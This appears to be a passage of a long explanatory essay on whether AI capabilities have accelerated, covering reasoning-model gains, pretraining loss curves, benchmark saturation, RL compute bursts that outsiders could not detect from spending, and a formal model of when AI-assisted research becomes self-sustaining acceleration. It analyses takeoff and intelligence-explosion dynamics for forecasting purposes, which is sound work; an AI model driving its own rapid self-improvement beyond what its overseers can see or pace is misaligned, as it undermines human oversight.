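Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the change was a one-off step, a faster pace or both. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date, measured how well each one predicted the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. They did this for four measures: the ECI, the METR time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

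On the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast, which suggests that capability jumped and then improved faster. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it isn't clear from the data whether there was a break in late 2024 or a gradual speed-up that began earlier.

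In the ECI table, GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model without long reasoning, scored 137.2 in February 2025, about 5 points below o1. That gap is a rough measure of the step, and equals around four months of progress at the pace since then. The step came over two releases. The preview version of o1 scored 135.2 in September 2024, only a point above the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of the following month, and the full o1 added 7 points by December.

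Epoch cautions that developers used more RL, models began producing reasoning tokens, and companies put more compute into each answer, all within the same few months. Tillman attributes most of the faster pace to longer thinking.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Its tasks give a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent RL training has not focused on this kind of work. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could also have missed a real break. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

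The turn to RL also continued long after 2024. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) cites an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers. The executive said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is a supplier's estimate of its own business, and it measures work rather than compute. Still, it suggests that developers did not switch on a single date, and a gradual switch would tend to change the rate of progress rather than cause a jump.

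### Pretraining loss barely moved

Until late 2026, outsiders could not tell how much of the gain from GPT-4o to o1 and o3 came from better pretrained models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, gave the first detailed answer. It plots the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from the company's codebase.

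The unit is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens in the test text (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or 40%.

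Pachocki acknowledges that this measure misses progress outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but does not lower its loss.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and stressed that the loss does not depend on the RL stage. He also set the loss figures beside scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported these values for OpenAI's models:

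| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining losses, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them but scored below o1 and o3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also differed little in loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

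This is the best public evidence that the late-2024 gains came from what happened after pretraining. A better starting model is also unlikely to explain o3's place on OpenAI's AIME chart, since o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss (0.904 and 0.902).

The figures do not separate the effect of RL from that of longer thinking, since o1 and o3 had much more of both than GPT-4o. They also do not prove that the three pretrained models were equally good at everything, because the test text is code. A model pretrained on more mathematics could be a better starting point for mathematical RL without predicting code any better.

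The scores also give a rough check on whether capability jumped relative to compute. On Epoch's table, o3 scores 4.5 points above o1 and used about ten times as much RL compute. At that rate, the three earlier tenfold increases on OpenAI's chart would add about 13 points, and o1 is 14 points above GPT-4o. On Anthropic's index, the same calculation predicts a gain of 19.5 points, but the actual gain was 15.5. GPT-4o is not the starting point of OpenAI's chart, so the match may be partly luck. But the scores can be explained without a jump above the trend. Progress was quick in late 2024 because OpenAI went through several tenfold increases in RL compute in a short time, starting from very little.

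### The fall in loss since early 2026

The loss series also has a sharp bend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work.

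If pretraining matters, OpenAI's index scores should have started rising faster at about the same time, and they did. They rose by about 10 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and by about 19 points a year from GPT-5.2 to Astra. The 19-point figure compares scores from two editions of the index, and the margin of error for GPT-5.2 is several points wide, so the true pace could be as low as 12 points a year. The highest score from any company also rose faster, but the change was much smaller, from about 13 points a year between o1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) to about 15 between Gemini 3 Pro and Astra.

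Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. He also passes on a worry about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if the new one produces longer tokens, each token is harder to predict. The loss would then look flat between those two models even if pretraining had improved. This would not affect the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, as long as all three used the new tokenizer.

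One result from outside OpenAI counts against a pure artefact. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset, with the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said this was in the same range as the loss of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship before Astra. A quirk of OpenAI's training data would be unlikely to help a competitor's model by the same amount, although the two companies have worked closely.

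As Kaplan has pointed out, a lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more useful product. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released after the original Astra, continues the steep fall in loss. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged it more intelligent than its predecessors but worse in many practical ways, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5, though this is only one user's impression.

### Tests that went from near zero to full marks

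While the index rose at a fairly steady rate, several individual tests went from almost impossible to almost solved. When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026. By then GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 80.5% and Astra 97.6%, according to AI Central's *Convergent Evolution*. Epoch corrected many of the problems between the early and late scores, so the two are not exactly comparable.

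ARC-AGI-3 places a model in game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% at the test's launch in March 2026 and 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version. Epoch saw a similar rise in the video game Slay the Spire, where the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty in six months.

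Steady growth in ability can produce jumps like these. For the mathematics index in its acceleration study, Epoch AI assumes that a model's chance of answering a question is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. As θ rises steadily, p follows an S-curve, going from 5% to 95% while θ grows by 5.9/a. If most questions in a test have similar difficulty, the overall score follows a similar S-curve, as with the clustered thresholds described earlier.

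The odds of solving a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem rose by a factor of about 770 between the benchmark's launch and the release of Astra, while the record index score rose by about 17 points. That is a factor of about 1.5 per index point. On ARC-AGI-3, the odds rose by a factor of more than 300 in about half a year, while the index gained roughly 7 points, or a factor of about 2.3 per point. The FrontierMath gain fits reasonably well with steady progress reaching a group of similarly difficult problems. The odds on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster relative to the index, so its questions are either more tightly bunched in difficulty or draw on an ability that improved faster than average.

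Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result depends partly on the test conditions. It scored 99.9% in a different setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that both runs used the same model, so the extra 37 points came entirely from letting it remember its own reasoning. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, still called Astra a "meaningful step change", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, while the organisation said that saturating the test was not proof of general intelligence.

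Broad averages rose much less than some individual benchmarks between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Astra gained 17 points on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 21 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only 4 on the ECI and 0.3 on another broad index, from the company Artificial Analysis. Someone who followed only the averages would have missed that AI had become able to solve nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems.

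Pachocki describes a similar moment inside OpenAI. The company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 suddenly began to produce groundbreaking results. He credits pretraining. Mowshowitz accepts the account but questions whether pretraining was the cause, since many things about the models were improving at once. Pachocki also writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

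### Research work inside AI companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that indices and benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at tasks of different lengths in the companies' own research. From these data, Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

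Forecasters often convert ECI scores into time horizons with a rule of thumb that every 5 index points double the horizon at 80% success. The resulting estimates are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure, and six hours, which is 41 times Google's.

Some of this gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on a generally skilled programmer. A specialist might finish the same task up to ten times faster, and the people giving models work at OpenAI and Google are specialists. If the full factor of ten applies, the remaining gaps are factors of about 3 and 4. By the same rule of thumb, those correspond to 9 to 10 index points, or seven to nine months of progress at the current pace.

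Naam's evidence on the rate of improvement is harder to explain away. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than benchmark trends predicted. A constant factor of ten would not explain this, because it would not change the growth rate. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI revised its method between its two reports. Researchers may also give the models harder or vaguer tasks as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even while ability grows.

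Results from other measurements are mixed. Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet automate the institute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on METR's evaluations of public models, and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Both findings can be true if models improve quickly on self-contained tasks while the rest of a researcher's job changes slowly.

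### How Ord's forecast has fared

In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump from a cheap tenfold increase in RL compute, after which each further increase would raise the total cost of training. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, argues that if the recent acceleration in METR's trend came from RL compute catching up with pretraining, it was a one-time effect that moved the longer-term trend forward by less than a year, and the pace should then drop back.

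As of October 2026, the index had risen at least as fast in the year after Ord wrote as in the year before. Not every developer needed enormous training runs to keep up. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, many of them much less. Epoch had put the largest runs of 2025 above that level. If Anthropic had met the rising compute requirements Ord described simply by using more compute, its training runs would have been far larger, so it must have found gains elsewhere, probably in better recipes and data.

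But Ord's forecast was about RL compute, and the loss data suggest that at OpenAI, RL gains slowed and pretraining gains replaced them. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat until the end of 2025, then began to fall steeply just as cheap RL scaling should have been running out. If RL gains had continued at their earlier rate, the faster progress in pretraining should have raised the index more sharply than it did.

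We would also expect this if both had continued and the index compresses progress at the top. A one-point gain at 160 may not represent the same improvement as one at 130. Knowing the RL compute of the 2026 models would settle whether the gain per tenfold increase in compute held up, but no company has published it.

Ord's doubt about the loss curve also affects his forecast. If the steep fall in 2026 is an artefact, pretraining improved less than OpenAI believes, and more of the year's progress must have come from RL, longer thinking and better recipes. That would weaken the case that RL scaling has slowed.

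## Could progress still jump if the curves stay smooth?

Progress could still jump, although a developer who repeats a known recipe with two or three times the compute should get roughly the score that the curve predicts. Compute can grow in bursts, a new recipe can start a new curve, and a small gain on a test can make a large practical difference. AI that speeds up AI research could also turn logarithmic returns into accelerating progress. The best public estimate is that this effect is too weak to sustain itself, but some of the estimate's inputs are uncertain by a factor of two.

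### The case against a jump

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch AI's data that a model's score on the Epoch index rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 15 points per tenfold increase. A company using the same recipe as its rivals would therefore need 100 times their compute to lead by 30 points. The paper also cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a hundredfold increase equals almost four years of worldwide growth. No company could buy that much compute without others noticing. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would be only about 15 points behind, or roughly a year of progress at the recent pace.

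The company would also have trained smaller models first, and it could have used their scores to forecast the larger model's. So both the company and its competitors should see a much more capable model coming.

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more general case for continuous progress that didn't rely on compute curves. He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse general AI would have almost as much impact as a better one. Someone would therefore build and use the worse version first, so powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He proposed testing this by whether the economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period.

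Christiano thought the best counterargument was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, where a modest biological difference led to an enormous difference in what the species can do. He replied that evolution never selected for abilities like science, whereas AI developers deliberately optimize for usefulness at every stage. He also acknowledged that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to the historical pattern.

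The compute curves suggest that each step up in compute brings a moderate gain, and Christiano's argument explains why companies would sell the product of each step instead of waiting for the last one. But both are mainly about the order in which things happen, not how fast, and progress can go through every intermediate stage very quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. Tom Davidson, whose model the post discusses, predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

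### Compute can grow in bursts

The earlier illustration used OpenAI's AIME slope of 16 points per tenfold increase in RL compute. On that same straight line, a developer gains 48 points a year while RL compute grows tenfold every four months, but only about 10 points a year once growth slows to fourfold a year.

Spending on RL could grow fast because it started so low. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on the RL stage was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and then billions. Going from $1 million to $1 billion is three tenfold increases, which would add another 48 points in the illustration.

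This weakens the claim that nobody can climb several steps unnoticed. Raising RL spending from $1 million to $100 million is two steps on the curve, but a company that already spends billions would show little change in its accounts. If Ord is right that companies increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, outsiders, who learned about the increase from the scores, could not have detected it from spending.

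The counterargument is that such a burst can happen only once per training stage. Once RL makes up a large part of the training budget, its compute can't grow much faster than the budget for long. If RL compute grew only as fast as the world's stock of chips, the gain in the illustration would be about 8 points a year. For another burst, developers would need another way of using compute that starts as a small part of the budget and brings comparable gains.

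Progress could still jump if a company ran a model with far more compute per task than it used in training. Tillman believes that in many cases this kind of scaling has no absolute ceiling, or that the ceiling is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the compute per task used in training. If so, a company could increase a trained model's compute per task tenfold several times and keep getting better results. Tillman notes that outsiders mostly can't see this happening. But each tenfold increase probably helps less beyond the training range, and someone has to pay for the extra compute on every task.

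Even on a log-linear curve, capability could therefore still jump within a short time if compute grew fast enough. The companies don't publish how fast their RL compute is growing.

### A new recipe starts a new curve

Each curve in the controlled experiments describes one training recipe applied to one starting model, so changing either can shift it. Khatri and colleagues gained 9 points by using more precise arithmetic in one layer, and in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, better pretraining made the curve higher and steeper. In both cases, extending the old curve would have given too low a forecast.

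The log-linear formula lets us calculate how large such a change would have to be. If a new recipe reaches the same score with 1/m as much compute, it raises the score at equal compute by b × log10(m), where b is the gain per tenfold increase in compute. With the AIME slope of 16 points, a recipe that halves the compute needed adds about 5 points, and one that needs a tenth as much adds 16. A jump of 30 points would take a 75-fold reduction in compute.

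Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast recipes improve. One finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year from pretraining improvements alone. Estimates for the whole training process range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. A 75-fold saving would take almost four years at the threefold rate and nearly two at the tenfold rate. To cause a jump of that size, one discovery would have to save as much compute as many discoveries normally do together.

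The introduction of large-scale RL on verifiable rewards is the closest recent example. On the Epoch index, o1 scores about 14 points higher than GPT-4o, which equals about a year of progress at the pace since then, but three to five years at the pace before it. People who knew only the earlier trend would have called this a jump, and nobody could have predicted it from a pretraining curve, because the two models' pretraining losses were almost the same.

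Developers, at least, should see a gain coming because they normally test a new recipe in small runs, but those runs can understate it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. Some improvements help mainly in large models and would look unimpressive in a small trial. Khatri and colleagues' runs with longer answers showed a related problem, since the recipe that did best in the end was behind at first.

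In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. As long as A stays larger than T, meaning the algorithms could use more compute than the developer has, a tenfold increase in compute raises capability a hundredfold. Once T is larger than A, the same increase raises capability only tenfold. They use this formula to argue that better algorithms alone may not be enough for rapid progress. It also implies that a developer whose algorithms could use more compute than it has could get an unusually large gain from its next big training run.

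The curves are therefore good evidence against a jump relative to compute only while the recipe stays fixed. For new recipes, the evidence comes from past improvements, where gains of several times a year are normal and a 75-fold gain from a single change would be exceptional.

### Equal steps with unequal consequences

Equal gains in a score can have very unequal practical effects, as in the earlier example of answers that need ten correct steps. The difference is larger for longer tasks. Suppose a model's success rate on each step rises by 3 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, and a task fails if any step is wrong.

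| Success rate per step | Chance of completing a 50-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 93% | 3% | 10 steps |
| 96% | 13% | 17 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |

Each increase adds the same 3 points to the success rate per step, so a plot of that rate alone would be a straight line. The first two increases take the model from almost never finishing a 50-step task to finishing it about one time in eight. The third takes more compute, but with it the model succeeds more often than not, and the longest task it can do half the time becomes four times as long.

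Willison felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line" and could now solve much harder coding problems. This is one programmer's impression, but it concerns coding, where one mistake can spoil an hour of correct steps.

One reply is that the last few percentage points of accuracy are usually the hardest to gain. In the table, going from 96% to 99% per step means removing three quarters of the remaining errors, yet a straight line on a logarithmic axis implies that this takes the same proportional increase in compute as removing 30% of them at the start. If errors instead shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, as in Tan and colleagues' formula, the length of task a model can complete also grows by a roughly constant factor each time, with no sudden change at the end.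 This growth can also be very slow. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ord described a scaling relationship in which halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute. If errors per step followed it, nobody could afford to go from 96% to 99%.

Another reply is that real tasks allow corrections. A model that detects a failed test can go back and fix the mistake, so it doesn't need 50 perfect steps in a row. It can complete some long tasks with less compute, so its success rate rises over a wider range of compute. The sharpest jumps should therefore appear in tasks where mistakes are hard to notice or undo.

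In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord points out that the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a fixed opponent. On that measure, the same programs improved exponentially. Neither description is more correct, and the same is true of the Epoch index. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the index score. On that scale, returns to compute follow a steep power law, and capability grows about 90-fold each time compute doubles. The returns look logarithmic partly because of the scale the test designers chose, so we can't infer from them alone whether the consequences of the next step will be small.

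A smooth average does little to rule out a jump in a single ability, and it doesn't predict when a model will start to succeed at tasks that require a chain of skills.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The previous arguments treat the growth of compute and the improvement of recipes as given. AI may now be speeding up both. If a more capable model helps researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce a more capable model, each improvement can speed up the next. I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

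A small model, simplified from the one that Cunningham and colleagues use, shows how this can happen even if scores rise only with the logarithm of compute:

S = s × ln(A × T)

R = e^(u × S)

growth rate of A = k × R / A^(1/r)

S is the model's index score and T is training compute. A is algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when a developer needs half as much compute for the same capability. A × T is often called effective compute. R is research effort, including help from AI, and u is the proportional increase in R for each extra index point. The constant k sets the starting speed. Dividing by A^(1/r) represents ideas becoming harder to find, and r is the return to research. If r is 1, doubling research effort eventually doubles algorithmic efficiency.

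Now hold training compute and the number of human researchers fixed. Substituting the first line into the second shows that R grows in proportion to A^(s × u). The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(s × u − 1/r), so it increases as A increases if:

r × s × u > 1

Above this threshold, AI progress keeps speeding up without any more compute or people, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Below it, progress from algorithms alone gradually slows. The logarithm in the first line doesn't prevent acceleration, because the exponential in the second line cancels it.

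Much therefore depends on that second line, which assumes that each index point makes research a fixed percentage more productive. If each point instead added a fixed absolute amount, research effort would grow only with the logarithm of A, and the difficulty of finding new ideas would eventually outweigh that growth for any value of r. Nobody knows which assumption is more accurate, and Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no direct evidence about u.

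The table shows the model with r = 1 and s = 6.5, keeping training compute and human effort fixed. Algorithmic efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

| Proportional gain in research effort per index point (u) | Points gained in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.154 (the threshold) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.18 | 7.9 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
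| 0.20 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 74 |
| 0.20, with a new model only every six months | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.9 |

At the threshold, algorithms alone add about 7 points a year. If training compute also grew fourfold a year, the pace would start at about 16 points a year, close to the 14 that the index has recorded since o1, and would then rise because the extra compute would also make the AI more useful for research. With u at 0.20, the score goes to infinity shortly after the end of the third year. No real system would do that, but the row shows how fast the model's predictions diverge above the threshold. In every row, the score is still exactly log-linear in effective compute, although a chart against physical training compute would show a vertical line.

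### How close is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be about 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With s at 6.5, the loop sustains itself only if each index point adds more than about 15% to research effort. To estimate how much each point actually adds, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit then. By April 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Since this is below 15%, they conclude that the loop is not self-sustaining at present.

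The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely to be an overestimate, and research depends on computing experiments as well as people. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points is about 4% per point.

But an average over two years can hide a recent increase. Suppose the productivity gain went from one to two over the first 11 points and from two to four over the last 5. The recent figure would then be about 15% per point, at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising, and say their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

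The threshold, 1 / (r × s), is also uncertain. If the whole training process becomes ten times more efficient each year, the highest of the estimates they list, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The slope s may also be too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the gain attributed to compute in a comparison across models may come from better algorithms. If s were 4 and r were 1, the threshold would be 25%.

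A loop below the threshold would not become self-sustaining, but it could still make progress several times faster over a few years. If the other research inputs keep growing at a steady rate, feedback in the same model multiplies the long-run pace of algorithmic progress by at least 1 / (1 − r × s × u), compared with the same inputs and no feedback. This factor is about 2.4 when u is 0.09 and about 6.5 when u is 0.13.

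### What could slow the loop

The model assumes that each improvement immediately helps researchers find the next one. In practice, a developer first has to run experiments, train a new model and put it to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this delay the generation time. Ord proves that, however large the gain from each generation, scores can go to infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. The last row of the table uses the same numbers as the row above it, but research effort rises only every six months, when a new model arrives. The gain in the third year falls from 74 points to about 10, although progress still accelerates.

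Ord expects generation times to have a minimum. Redesigning the software around a model might take seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades. He thinks the fast improvement loops would soon stop producing gains if the slow ones did not change. He therefore considers the most likely pattern to be a period of acceleration while AI shortens the generation time, then fast but steady exponential growth, and finally a plateau.

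Cunningham and colleagues describe another limit, which they call a growth spurt. AI may improve some parts of training much more than others. If two parts each use half of the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, total compute falls by only about half, because the other part still has to run. Software that already runs at 50% efficiency can't get more than twice as fast. Acceleration from easy improvements would then stall until AI began to help with the hard ones.

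The loop might also speed up only some abilities. It needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, and a program can often check the results of that work. Mathematics and software could therefore advance quickly while less checkable work lagged behind. RL on verifiable rewards also favors checkable tasks, so the curves in this field would probably show the acceleration first and make it look more general than it was.

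### Signs of acceleration so far

Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* (2026) reports that the company's research organization uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. This ratio measures how much agents work but not how much research progress results, and people still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI says its system can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

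OpenAI's update of November 2026 suggests that the feedback is not yet strong. Strong feedback should show up early in the length of research tasks that OpenAI's models can complete, and Naam found that this length was growing slowly. But those data cover only a few months.

The strongest sign of acceleration comes from Anthropic. Naam reports that METR examined the company's internal capability index and found that it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, and left open how much AI contributed. Anthropic required METR to redact what Naam calls the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't decide between the two accounts. Even if METR is right, a loop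 below the threshold could produce a near-doubling.

Better measurements of u might not be enough to predict an explosion. Ord shows that whether growth runs away depends on how research responds over the whole future range of capability, and that strong returns later can make up for weak returns now. A measured value above or below the threshold is therefore evidence for or against an explosion, but it isn't decisive. In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord told Wiblin (2026) that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

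He also warns against treating anything short of an explosion as safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring as much progress as ten years did before, and every model could still fall on the same smooth curve when plotted against effective compute.
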